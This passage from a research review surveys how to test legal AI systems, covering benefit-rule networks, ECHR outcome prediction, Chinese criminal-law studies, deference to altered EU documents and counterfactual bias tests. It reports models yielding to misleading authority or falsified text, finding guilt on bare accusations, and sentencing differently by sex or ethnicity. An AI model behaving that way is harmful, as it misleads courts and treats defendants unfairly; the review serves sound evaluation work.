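Half the claims in the distance test are eligible, so a score of 50.1% is no better than a network would get by granting every claim. On the age test, a network could have scored 57.5% by refusing every claim, which is higher than the first network's score.

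The networks learned more about age and distance from 2,400 single-failure claims than from 50,000 ordinary ones, but accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. A developer who chose between the two smaller networks by that score would therefore pick the one that had learned nothing about distance.

The networks could learn the two conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the 52 irrelevant features, networks trained on 50,000 ordinary claims scored above 97% on every test. In the full data, the other conditions probably accounted for so many refusals that learning these two would have barely improved the networks' accuracy.

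### Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues also applied the method to real law, the articles of the Dutch civil code on when a person must compensate others for damage caused by a wrongful act. They reduced the articles to five conditions and ten yes-or-no facts, so only 1,024 cases are possible. The duty to compensate exists in 112 of them.

Networks with one or two hidden layers made no mistakes after training on 5,000 cases, but this set repeated the same possible cases many times. The researchers note that anyone who has every possible case could just look up the answer, so they trained other networks on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possibilities. These networks scored between 98% and 99% on the ordinary test and between 97% and 98% on the full list of 1,024 possible cases.

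One of the five conditions is imputability, which means that the law attributes the act to the person, for instance because she was at fault. The test for this condition used 128 cases that met every other condition. The act was imputable in 112 of these, so a network that ignored imputability would score 87.5%. The networks trained on 500 cases scored between 91% and 94%, which is not far above that figure.

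Steging and colleagues report that the network with three hidden layers wrongly found a duty to compensate in 87.5% of the cases where the act was not imputable. But its 91.45% accuracy on this test implies a figure closer to two thirds. Either way, its rulings would make most of these defendants pay for damage the law does not attribute to them.

### The right facts used in the wrong way

An auditor without time to build such tests might ask which facts influence the network most. Bench-Capon tried an early version of this by training a network in reverse, with the outcome as its input and the facts of the claim as its outputs. An output near 0.5 suggested that a fact had no bearing on eligibility. Being a spouse came out at 0.995 and absence from the UK at 0.016, so both clearly mattered. Distance came out at 0.56 and patient type at 0.41, although eligibility depends on both. An eligible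 claimant can live at any distance if the patient is of the right type, so neither fact indicates eligibility by itself.

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij used two modern tools, LIME and SHAP (which uses Shapley values), to estimate how much each fact influenced the benefit networks. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary claims, SHAP estimated that distance had about as much influence as the irrelevant features, and it did not rank sex or patient type among the 20 most influential features. These results correctly suggested that the network had not learned the rule.

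The tools were less helpful with the network trained on 50,000 ordinary claims. SHAP now ranked distance and patient type among the most influential facts, with the irrelevant features well below them. Sex had little influence, as expected, since it matters only between the ages of 60 and 65. The network scored only 64.4% on the distance test, even though this ranking makes it look as if it had learned the rule. It used distance, but not as the law requires. A pair of claims at 40 and 60 miles could reveal the error.

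*Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij) applies the method to Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Legal experts helped break the article down into five issues, which depend on 32 yes-or-no facts. The state violates the article only if all five issues go against it. The researchers generated artificial cases from this structure. They measured success on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

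After training on 5,000 cases, the networks scored 99.5 on the ordinary test but only 93.1 and 94.9 on the tests for the two most complex issues. New training data, in which every case without a violation failed on only one issue, raised those two scores to 98.3 and 99.1. The ordinary score also rose slightly, to 99.9, whereas with the benefit, better grounds had reduced accuracy.

Real files contain mistakes and omissions, so the researchers also reversed some of the facts in the training cases or marked them as unknown. The single-failure data still gave better results when fewer than about 30% of the facts were wrong, and at every level of missing facts they tried except when all the facts were removed. The advantage was greatest with small training sets, which are common in law.

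All these experiments used small networks and artificial cases in which each fact was already a separate entry, so they don't show how a large language model would respond to changed facts in a written file. The experiments also required a complete statement of the rule, and Steging and colleagues acknowledge that a program written directly from such a statement would do better than their networks. The method therefore seems most useful to someone who must check a system someone else built, or who knows only some of the legal conditions.

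### Predicting judgments from Strasbourg

Real judgments have no answer key of this kind, so researchers have compared what influences a model with what the judges relied on. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, used a dataset of 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a language model specialised in legal text, to predict from the facts of a case which of three outcomes applied to each article of the Convention: the applicant claimed a violation and won, claimed one and lost, or never claimed one.

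The model found 78% of the violations but only 10% of the claims the judges rejected. It labelled most rejected claims as if nobody had made them. It was therefore weakest on why the judges found no violation rather than a violation, which is the contrast a losing applicant would probably ask about.

The researchers then used two methods to rank the paragraphs of each case by their influence on the prediction. Integrated Gradients gradually turns a blank text into the real one and measures how the output responds. The contrastive method looks at the part of the model's internal representation that separates the predicted outcome from an alternative, called the foil. It masks one paragraph at a time to find which ones matter to the choice between the two.

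They compared both rankings with the paragraphs that the judges cited. A correlation of 1 would mean complete agreement and 0 no relationship. Across the three kinds of outcome, the correlations ranged from 0.003 to 0.094 in absolute value. When the contrastive method explained rejected claims with a violation as the foil, the correlation was −0.06.

One case concerned a father's access to his child. The judges found that the state had violated his right to family life but not his right to a fair trial, and the model correctly predicted that there was no fair trial violation. The contrastive method's top-ranked paragraph described a court dismissing the father's request because he had not submitted the required documents. This supports the prediction, and the judges had cited it too. But the next paragraph described someone refusing to cooperate with supervised meetings, which the researchers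 thought pointed towards a violation. Integrated Gradients' top-ranked paragraph reported that the child had been pleased to see her father, which the researchers also read as favouring him.

The low correlations could mean that the model does not use the judges' grounds, or that the two methods fail to detect what it does use. The comparison is also imperfect, because a computer search identified the cited paragraphs and judges may mention facts that did not affect the outcome. Staliūnaitė and colleagues had 50 cases in which a legal expert had marked the important facts, but used the larger set instead.

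Their third method, Concept Erasure, removes the information about one legal concept from the model's internal representation and checks whether the predictions get worse. The researchers found no statistically significant decline for any concept and concluded that the model's predictions are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning.

The small sets of annotated cases make this result hard to interpret. The largest decline, 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, would be serious if it were real. For 11 of the 20 concepts connected with the right to a fair trial, the classifier used to detect the concept scored zero on the test cases even before the erasure. The model may never have represented those concepts, or the researchers may have had too few examples to find them.

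Staliūnaitė and colleagues warn that such a model may depend on spurious correlations, meaning features that accompany an outcome in past cases without being a legal ground for it. If most complaints against one country had succeeded, for example, a model could predict violations from the country's name. They mention 2022 work by Santosh and colleagues that tried to remove such misleading cues and bring a model's predictions closer to experts' reasoning.

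But experts may not agree on that reasoning. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues found low agreement on the grounds for outcomes, both between models and experts and among the experts. So a model that disagrees with one lawyer about which paragraphs are important may still have used the right grounds. Experts can more easily agree that a country's name should not decide a case, and a tester can check whether it does by changing the name and keeping the legally material facts the same.

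## Do language models respond to the facts that matter in law?

The networks in the benefit experiments received each fact as a separate entry. A language model receives a written file and must work out which sentences matter, so a tester has to edit the file and see whether the answer changes.

A model that refuses every claim for the hospital benefit passes every should-not-change test, because changing the claimant's religion or the order of the paragraphs never changes the outcome. A model that reverses its answer after any edit passes every should-change test, at least where only two outcomes are possible. Neither model has learned anything about the benefit, and a tester needs both kinds of test to detect both.

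### Two scores and a third

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, give each half its own score. Let x be the original case, τ(x) the edited version and f the model. On should-not-change pairs they measure invariance:

Inv(f) = the share of pairs in which f(τ(x)) = f(x)

On should-change pairs they measure change alignment:

Align(f) = the share of pairs in which f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x)

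A model that always refuses has an invariance of 1 and a change alignment of 0, while a model that reverses its answer after every edit has an invariance of 0 and a change alignment of 1.

Under this definition, change alignment counts any change of answer, right or wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' bribery cases, the edits include a defendant's surrender to the police. Article 67 of China's Criminal Law, which allows lighter punishment for surrender, then also applies. A model that responded by dropping the bribery article would score as well as one that added Article 67.

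Readers therefore also need the third score, statute correctness, which is the share of should-change cases where the model names exactly the articles that apply after the edit. This score can also mislead, because a model that wrongly listed Article 67 before the edit would be correct afterward without having responded to the edit.

### GPT-5.2 on both halves

To test whether models change their answers when they should, Chen and colleagues constructed 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases under Chinese law. The cases in a pair differ in facts such as the amount involved, the defendant's role, his state of mind or whether he surrendered, and a label shows whether the applicable articles should change. To test whether models keep their answers when nothing should change, the researchers appended misleading text, such as invented authority or pressure to reach a particular verdict, to real cases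 from two existing collections. Their wider scheme also covers changes to a defendant's sex, ethnicity or wealth, which raise separate questions.

The researchers tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 on its own and as part of LexGuard, a system they built that adds a logic solver.

| Score | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Change alignment | 0.743 | 0.835 |
| Statute correctness | 0.691 | 0.770 |
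| Invariance under misleading additions | 0.057 | 0.260 |
| Share of correct answers lost after the addition | 0.563 | 0.499 |

By the definition of change alignment above, GPT-5.2 kept its old answer in about a quarter of the cases where the law required a new one. An appendix to the paper instead defines change alignment as the average score for matching the new articles, so the figure may partly measure correctness.

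GPT-5.2 gave the same answer after a misleading addition in only 6% of pairs, but this invariance figure probably makes the model look less stable than it is. Each answer is a whole list of articles. The real cases involve about five applicable articles each, and replacing one of them counts as a change.

GPT-5.2's original list was also nearly always wrong. It was right both before and after the addition in 0.8% of pairs, and 56% of its initially correct answers became wrong after the addition. This implies that it had the complete list right in about 2% of the original cases, so the misleading text mostly changed one wrong list into another.

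By the same arithmetic, LexGuard gets about 31% of the original cases right. But in an appendix table that breaks down its results on 268 pairs by type of addition, the figure is between 5% and 11%. LexGuard may well be more stable than GPT-5.2 alone, but it isn't clear from these numbers by how much.

LexGuard also handles some kinds of edit better than others. In a breakdown of 296 edited cases, it scored 81% on the articles defining specific offences when the edit changed the course of conduct, but 51% when the edit changed someone's state of mind or role. Only 24 cases were of the latter kind. If the low score held in a larger sample, it would be a serious weakness, since intent often separates one offence from another.

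### How the solver checks the elements

LexGuard first uses a language model to turn each statute into formal conditions of this form:

ArticleGuard(a, x) ∧ ClauseGuard(c, x) ⇒ Penalty(c, x)

The article guard checks whether case x falls within the general scope of article a, for instance whether the defendant is the kind of person who can commit the offence. The clause guard checks the finer requirements of clause c, such as intent, harm, causation, thresholds and exceptions. If both are satisfied, the clause's range of penalties applies.

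Two language-model agents then read the file, one as prosecutor and one as defence lawyer, and each proposes facts and statutes. The solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together, rejects any statute whose conditions the facts don't meet. If the two agents' proposals conflict, the solver identifies the conflict and sends the agents back to the file.

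Chen and colleagues demonstrate this on a man who sold 2 grams of methamphetamine for 1,000 yuan. The solver checks the drug trafficking clauses in order of severity. The first requires a large quantity or severe circumstances, the second 10 to 50 grams, and the third a small quantity with a serious circumstance. None of these fits, so the fourth applies, with a maximum of three years in prison. If the quantity were 20 grams instead of 2, the second clause would apply and the minimum sentence would be seven years. Changing the man's schooling would not affect the solver's result, because no condition mentions schooling.

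The solver's results depend on the facts the agents give it, and some of those facts appear to be wrong in the demonstration. The agents recorded earlier convictions and a voluntary surrender. The printed case description mentions administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment but no earlier prison sentence, and it says the police arrested the man. The solver reasoned correctly from what the agents recorded, so it confirmed both the article that increases punishment for repeat offenders and the one that allows a reduction for surrender, although the case description supports neither finding.

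Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in identifying a person or condition carries through to LexGuard's result, and that the system handles only statutes, not case law or open-textured norms. It assumes that each provision has one definite reading, so it can't fully represent a rule that the legislature deliberately left vague.

Even so, LexGuard's advantage over a plain model depends on the solver. On one collection of real cases, GPT-5.2 alone scored 69.9 out of 100 for finding the right specific articles, and LexGuard scored 79.0. Without the solver, LexGuard's arguing agents scored 61.0, which is worse than GPT-5.2 alone.

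### Guilty with or without the decisive fact

Models' errors on should-change tests can fall mostly in one direction. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, examined whether models still find a criminal charge established after the fact supporting it is removed.

The dataset contains 11,478 pairs of case descriptions covering 261 Chinese charges. In each pair, the facts of one version establish the charge, and the other version changes a single decisive condition so that they no longer do. The changed condition is an element of the offence, such as knowing that goods were stolen, in about 36% of pairs and a justification, such as self-defence, in 18%. In the rest, it concerns the defendant's responsibility, such as his age. A language model wrote the edits, and two criminal-law students independently reviewed each pair.

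The models were Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, both small by current standards. Qwen classified the charge as established in both versions for 624 of the 1,147 pairs the researchers set aside for development.

Another experiment reduced 1,150 files to a statement that the defendant was accused of the charge. Qwen found the charge established in 93.8% of them, compared with 97.7% when it had the full facts. A defendant who asked this system what would have changed its answer might get no useful reply, because removing every fact about what he did rarely changed it.

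Ordinary further training largely fixed the problem on the test pairs but not on cases from two other collections. After training on 9,181 pairs, Qwen corrected 96% of the test pairs where it had found guilt in both versions, without losing any of the guilty verdicts that the facts supported. Wang and colleagues then gave it cases from the other collections, from which they had removed facts needed to prove the charge. Qwen still found the charge established in 94% of these cases from one collection, 96.5% from the other, and all of the bare accusations.

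In the training pairs, an edit typically added a fact that defeated the charge, such as an attack the defendant was fending off. The later test only removed support for the charge. The model had probably learned to recognise an excuse rather than to check whether the file supported every element of the charge. Wang and colleagues also suspect that it learned a shortcut from how they constructed the pairs. For the hospital benefit, training on claims that failed only one condition improved the networks' grounds for their decisions, but here training on pairs mainly taught the model to pass tests built in the same way.

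The paper's own correction, PROSE, changes the model's weights. It measures how the model's internal activity differs between the two versions in pairs the model already gets right, then uses that difference to move wrong guilty verdicts towards "not established", with penalties for disturbing correct verdicts. In test pairs where the models had found guilt in both versions, the corrected Qwen got both verdicts right 76% of the time and the corrected GLM 62%.

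Judging this repair requires both halves of the test. The "uniform shift" in the table lowers the model's guilt score by the same amount in every case.

| Qwen3-8B | Charge found established on a bare accusation | Charge found established on full facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Uniform shift | 0.2% | 69.4% |
| PROSE | 10.3% | 86.1% |

The uniform shift performs best on bare accusations, but it also rejects almost a third of well-supported charges. PROSE rejects fewer of those. In the other two collections, however, the corrected models still found the charge established in 46% to 50% of files with insufficient facts.

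Wang and colleagues selected cases that they could edit, so these rates don't estimate how often such errors would occur in a real court's caseload. Their labels cover only whether the written facts support a charge, not whether a witness is credible.

### The wrong law and other people's opinions

Models can also respond to things that should make no difference. In *J&H*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and the specialised legal model Farui, on Chinese criminal cases. Each model had to choose among four charges, the correct one and three others that lawyers easily confuse with it. The researchers then added misleading material at each step of a legal syllogism: the rule, the facts and the conclusion. The table gives the range across the five models on 3,323 cases, as a percentage of each model's original accuracy.

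| Change to the file or question | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remark about fine or stormy weather | None to 0.5% |
| Everyday words replaced by synonyms | None to 0.2% |
| Legal terms replaced by legal synonyms | 5% to 10% |
| Statute on a similar offence | 3% to 31% |
| Mention of a different offence the defendant committed earlier | 2% to 36% |
| Schoolchild's mistaken opinion about the charge | 8% to 38% |
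| Lawyer's or judge's mistaken opinion | 19% to 44% |

Farui was initially the most accurate model, at 84.9%. Adding one sentence that reported a legal professional's mistaken view reduced its accuracy to 55.5%, although the file still contained all the facts and the opinion included no reason to read them differently.

A should-not-change test is valid only if the law gives both versions of the facts the same answer. This is obviously true when only the weather differs, and Hu and colleagues explain that under Chinese law an earlier offence doesn't affect which offence the defendant committed this time. Another of their tests is more doubtful. They added elements of a similar offence to the end of the facts, which reduced accuracy by as much as 37%. But the added elements might change the right answer, in which case a model that switched would be correct.

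Better instructions did not reliably help. When Hu and colleagues told the models to reason step by step through the elements of the crime, the losses from these added elements stayed much the same. Adding two worked examples reduced one model's loss from 31% to 3% but increased Farui's from 12% to 27%. Chen and colleagues tried similar instructions with GPT-5.2, and its invariance under misleading additions remained below 0.08.

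*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on European Union law rather than criminal charges, using 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The models answered from memory, then with the correct documents, and then with documents in which the researchers had altered details such as dates, scope or the relation between provisions. These are the results for four of the models.

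| Model | From memory | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

With the altered documents, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the documents were leading them to particular wrong answers. A few false passages were enough to cause much of the drop in scores. The 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS scored 88.4% when all the passages were correct and 35.7% when a fifth of them were altered.

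Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more, but the evidence is thin because most comparisons are between different model families. Within families, Qwen-3 8B deferred slightly less than the 4B version, and the two sizes of GPT-OSS scored almost the same. The researchers also consider the problem worse in law than in medicine, but four of the seven models scored lower with misleading medical texts than with misleading legal ones.

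Also, following an altered document may not be a mistake in legal reasoning. Statutes change, and a model should prefer the current text to what it learned in training. The instructions allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading, but a skilfully altered date looks like any other date. A judge with a falsified copy of a regulation would make the same mistake unless she checked the official version. This result is a strong reason to verify documents before giving them to a model. The experiment with mistaken opinions is better evidence that models disregard the law and facts they are given.

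### The same question asked twice

All these comparisons assume that the model would give the same answer again if the file were unchanged. That may be false, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random.

If a model refuses a claim in four runs out of ten and grants it in six, two independent runs on the same file agree with a probability of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. A tester who ran each version once would therefore measure an invariance of about 0.52 for edits that had no effect. On should-change pairs, she would measure a change alignment of about 0.48 even if the model had ignored every edit.

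To avoid this, she can run each version many times and compare the proportions of refusals. If refusals rise from four in ten to nine in ten after she changes the claimant's age, the age probably matters. If they rise only to five in ten, she needs more runs to tell. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by taking whichever of the two possible answers has the higher internal score in the model, which removes the random choice of words. Chen and colleagues' invariance score doesn't separate the effect of misleading text from ordinary variation between runs.

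Rewording has a similar effect, which matters because two clerks may describe the same events differently. The losses from legal synonyms in the table above are worrying because Hu and colleagues had legal experts choose replacements that should leave the law and facts unchanged. The near-zero figures for everyday synonyms compare average accuracy, so they could hide changes in individual cases. If rewording turned right answers wrong for 100 defendants and wrong answers right for 100 others, the average would stay the same. Finding such changes requires comparing the answers before and after rewording in each case.

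The format of a question can matter even more. In Molfetta and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 87% on standard legal exam questions across three subjects. Its average fell to 52% when they replaced the correct option with a statement that none of the options was correct. When they removed the question, including the facts, and showed only the options, it averaged 65%, while guessing would have scored about 25%. A high exam score is therefore weak evidence that a model used the facts. The other format changes they tested, such as renumbering the options, moved the averages of Gemini and GPT-OSS 120B by no more than about six percentage points.

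A user could ask the model which facts would have changed its answer, but the reply is another output and may not match what the model does when those facts change.

### Case law, open standards and newer models

Three of these four studies use Chinese criminal statutes, which list the elements of each offence, so a tester can remove one. Even with these statutes, Wang and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed on whether to keep 12% of the pairs, though some of those disagreements may have been about clumsy drafting rather than the law. Two South African judges read the standard "exceptional circumstances" differently in the same appeal. Under a standard like that, a tester may have no agreed answer to compare with the model's.

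Precedents settle the outcome for only some combinations of factors. In the trade-secret example, one precedent settled four of the 16 possible combinations. A tester could use settled combinations to build pairs of cases where the model's answer should change and pairs where it should not, but a judge would most want advice on the open ones. For those, the tester could still check whether the model gives the same answer when the same facts are worded differently.

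Some tests in which the model's answer should not change would also need revision. Hu and colleagues' experiment treats a judge's opinion about the charge as a distraction. In a common-law system, however, a higher court's ruling on similar facts may bind the judge deciding the case, and a model that ignored a binding ruling would be wrong. The tester would have to vary which court gave the opinion and whether it was part of a ruling, and pass the model only if it followed the binding opinions and disregarded the others.

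The tendency to follow misleading material is probably not limited to Chinese law, since different models also showed it with EU legislation. It is harder to predict how strong the tendency would be in a court's own system, because the tests used multiple-choice questions, lists of articles and yes-or-no verdicts. These are all simpler than a draft ruling, in which a model might mention a misleading authority and then reject it.

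Newer models seem better at ordinary cases. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on one collection of real cases, GPT-4o scored 65.2 for finding the right specific articles and GPT-5.2 scored 76.5. On the other collection, GPT-4o scored 70 and GPT-5.2 scored either 75.5 or 69.9, depending on the table in the paper. On that same collection, the typical error in predicting sentence length fell from 33 months to 15.

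It is much less clear whether they also respond better to the right facts. The older models in *J&H* chose from four charges, whereas GPT-5.2 had to list every applicable article, so their losses are not comparable. In the EU-law experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model from memory and with correct documents. With altered documents, however, it scored less than half as much as Llama-3.1 8B, the weakest model with correct documents. GPT-5.2 is the newest model the four studies tested, and developers have released others since.

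## Can changing a person's sex or ethnicity in the file reveal discrimination?

Language models sometimes change their answer because the file reports a lawyer's mistaken opinion. It would be worse if they changed it because the file describes the defendant as a woman or a member of an ethnic minority. An auditor can test for this by changing only that description and comparing the model's answers to the two versions of the file.

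Changing a person's sex or ethnicity in the file should not change the advisor's answer wherever the law makes that characteristic irrelevant. The hospital benefit has different pension ages for men and women, so an auditor testing it for sex discrimination needs claimants who have reached both ages, such as 70-year-olds.

### The same employee, with a different sex

Almost the same question arises in American employment law. Phenomenal World (2019) discusses *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a ruling in which the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

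The best-known recent example is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock after he joined a gay softball league. The Supreme Court had to decide whether firing someone for being gay is discrimination "because of" sex. The majority imagined two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and otherwise alike. If the employer fires only the man, his sex is a but-for cause of the firing, even though his attraction to men is also a cause.

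Justice Alito objected in dissent that this comparison changes sexual orientation as well as sex, since the man is gay and the woman is heterosexual. If one compares a gay man with a lesbian, the employer fires both. The majority answered that such an employer discriminates against each of them.

An auditor can run into the same disagreement without noticing it. Suppose a hiring model rejects gay applicants. If a file reads "sex: male, partner: male" and the auditor changes the first entry to female, the applicant becomes a heterosexual woman and the model accepts her. If the file reads "sex: male, orientation: gay", the same edit turns the applicant into a gay woman, and the model still rejects her. The test shows an effect of sex with the first file and none with the second, although both files describe the same man and the model hasn't changed.

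### When a postcode stands in for ethnicity

Suppose 2,000 claimants meet all six conditions for the hospital benefit, 1,000 from each of two ethnic groups. In group A, 800 live in a southern postcode and 200 in a northern one. In group B, 200 live in the southern postcode and 800 in the northern one. Both postcodes meet the legal requirement on distance from the hospital, but the system refuses everyone in the southern one.

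| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the recorded ethnicity | No decision changes |
| Change the postcode to the other one | All 2,000 decisions change |
| Compare the two groups | The system refuses 80% of group A and 20% of group B |

The system never uses the ethnicity entry, so swapping it reveals nothing, and deleting it would change nothing either. Lawyers in Europe discuss such cases as indirect discrimination, and American employment lawyers as disparate impact. A neutral criterion that mainly hurts one group can be lawful if it is sufficiently justified, but this postcode rule has no basis in the benefit's conditions.

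A written file contains many more stand-ins. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) tested how well language models can infer ethnicity from names in Florida and North Carolina voter files. The best accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 68.2% for a standard method that combines surnames with neighbourhoods. This doesn't show that a model makes the inference when it decides a claim. But an auditor who changes a defendant's stated ethnicity and not his name may leave in the clue the model uses.

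### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, argue that it is not enough for a system to ignore protected characteristics. Under their definition, the system must treat a person as it would have treated her if she had belonged to another group and everything that depends on group membership had changed too. In symbols, it must satisfy

P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

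for every output y and every alternative group a′. Here a is the person's actual group and x stands for her other recorded features. Ŷ(a′) is the output she would have received as a member of a′. The background circumstances that ethnicity does not influence stay fixed, while the postcode can change. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, paraphrases the definition as changing only the protected characteristic with "everything else remaining equal", but that wording fits the simple swap better.

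Applying the definition requires a causal model of where people live. In a simple model, each claimant has a number, evenly distributed between 0 and 1, that sums up every influence on her address except ethnicity. Members of group A live in the south if their number is below 0.8, and members of group B do if theirs is below 0.2. A southern claimant from group A has a number below 0.8, and three quarters of that range lies above 0.2. So there is a 75% chance that she would have lived in the north and received the benefit if she had belonged to group B. The system is certain to refuse her as a member of group A, so it does not meet the definition.

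The result depends on the causal model. If the other influences on her address in group A were unrelated to those she would have faced in group B, the chance would be 80%. If ethnicity had no influence on where people live, and the two were correlated only for historical reasons, her postcode would stay the same and the system would pass. The housing figures fit all three accounts. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) treats making such assumptions explicit as a strength of causal methods, but warns that ideas of fairness can mislead when they conflict with the real causal relationships.

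A system can also violate counterfactual fairness by applying the contributions rule exactly as written. Suppose employers discriminate against group A, so its members more often miss contributions. A woman in group A who is refused because she has only three contributions might well have had four if she had belonged to group B. That may be a good argument against the rule, but an official can't ignore the statute, and an auditor can't count the refusal as an error.

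A later variant counts only the effects of ethnicity that occur through routes someone has judged unfair. It could count effects through the postcode but not those through contributions. But Phenomenal World objects that this still changes race at the top of a diagram and traces the effects.

### Sixteen models and 1,100 Chinese judgments

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) carried out the simple swap on a large scale. It used 1,100 documents from Chinese criminal cases and 65 extra-legal factors with 161 possible values in total. One version of each document for each value makes 177,100 versions.

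The versions that vary the defendant's sex state that the defendant is male, female or non-binary. The other facts stay the same, and if another passage contradicts the new statement, the model must follow the new statement. The researchers sent the model each version separately, told it to act as a judge, and asked for the charge, the verdict and the sentence in months.

Of the 65 factors, 25 describe the crime, the defendant or the victim, including ethnicity, religion, wealth and the season of the crime. The other 40 describe the procedure, including the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers removed cases in which the law makes a factor relevant. For example, they did not vary a defendant's occupation in bribery cases, because holding public office can be part of the offence.

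Some of the remaining factors may still carry information. The level of the court, for example, was one of the factors that affected sentences most often. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model might use the level of the court as a sign of how serious the crime was. That would be a poor reason for a longer sentence on the same facts, but it is different from prejudice against a group.

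The 16 models date from January 2024 to January 2025 and include Gemini Flash 1.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek V3. Most are small or medium-sized. Hu and colleagues used three measures:

- Inconsistency is the share of documents in which the output changes when the value of a factor changes, averaged over the factors.
- Bias means that a value makes sentences systematically longer or shorter. The researchers estimated this with a regression on the logarithm of the sentence, which compares versions of the same document.
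- Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from the real judge's sentence for one group than for another.

The last two can differ. In the paper's example, the real sentence is 150 months for both sexes, and a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is biased, but its errors are equally large for both sexes.

The table gives the range across models. The "temperature" setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For each model, the researchers made 96 comparisons between a value and a reference value, such as female with male. At their significance threshold, chance alone would produce about ten apparent effects per model.

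| Measure | 15 models at temperature 0 | 13 models at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 7.5% to 58.8% | 27.8% to 83.7% |
| Significant effects on the sentence | 12 to 39 | 11 to 22 |
| Significant effects on the size of the error | 9 to 35 | 5 to 23 |

At temperature 0, 14 of the 15 models showed more statistically significant effects on the sentence than chance would explain. The inconsistency figures are harder to interpret because they include ordinary variation between runs. Qwen2.5 72B changed its output in 14% of documents at temperature 0 and in 60% at temperature 1, so most of the 60% probably reflects randomness. The randomness also seems to hide bias, since fewer effects appeared at temperature 1.

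Of the nine models that Hu and colleagues list as responding significantly to the defendant's sex, six gave women longer sentences, although the paper says that such models generally treat women more leniently, as earlier research had found for human decision-makers. Gemini Flash 1.5 gave women sentences about 11% longer, or some four months on a three-year sentence, while Phi 4 gave them sentences about 3% shorter. Six of the eight models that responded to ethnicity gave minority defendants shorter sentences, by up to 13%. These models clearly react to both characteristics, but the results don't support the claim that they simply copy the prejudices of human judges.

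One of the largest effects came from the judge's savings rather than any trait of the defendant. LFM 7B's sentences were about 40% shorter when the file described the judge as having no savings rather than a million yuan. Real files don't mention the judge's savings, so the model may have been reacting partly to how odd the detail was.

The models were also inaccurate, missing the real sentence by 65 months on average, and the more accurate ones tended to show more bias. Another weakness of the imbalanced inaccuracy measure is that it treats the human judges' sentences as the standard, and those may be biased too.

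### Newer models and other legal systems

Hu and colleagues found no improvement in newer models, but the 16 they tested all came out within about a year of each other. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on invented cases from ten fields, including criminal sentencing. Changing a name (James Smith to Jamal Washington, for example) or a similar marker of identity reversed 2.2% of decisions on average. Changing only punctuation or a single synonym reversed more, about 5%, and changing the prestige of a source reversed 5.8%.

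This apparent progress may reflect a much less sensitive test. The models chose between fixed options, so the test could have missed an 11% longer sentence. Each model also saw only ten pairs of this kind per field. Even if none of the ten answers changed, the true rate of change could still be around one in four. In another test, on 300 cases built from real COMPAS records, GPT-5.2 changed its answers more often than the 11 models together had on the invented cases.

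An auditor looking for small effects needs far more pairs. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment outside law that collected about four million answers from 19 models on texts that differed only in a name.

In family law, the outcome can be a number. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) asked four models how divorcing parents should divide the care of their children under Czech law. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The researchers also varied which parent had a problem such as drug use or violence, and repeated each query 20 times.

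When one parent had repeatedly hurt the other, GPT-5 nano proposed these average shares of care for the violent parent:

| Violent parent | With names | With neutral labels |
|---|---|---|
| Adam / Parent1 | 1.9% | 14.7% |
| Eve / Parent2 | 22.2% | 5.3% |

Parent2 did worse than Parent1 under neutral labels, but when the parents were given names, Eve did much better than Adam. The answers for Eve varied widely, so a few runs may account for much of her average. The two parents also differ in income and in who took parental leave, and a model could infer Parent2's sex from the leave. Harašta and colleagues call the results preliminary and do not claim to have established causes.

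*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) notes that the data in *LLMs on Trial* cover only Chinese law, and none of these studies repeats that work in another jurisdiction. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) extends the method to Korean court decisions, using pairs that differ only in protected characteristics such as gender, nationality or regional origin.

### Is race a switch?

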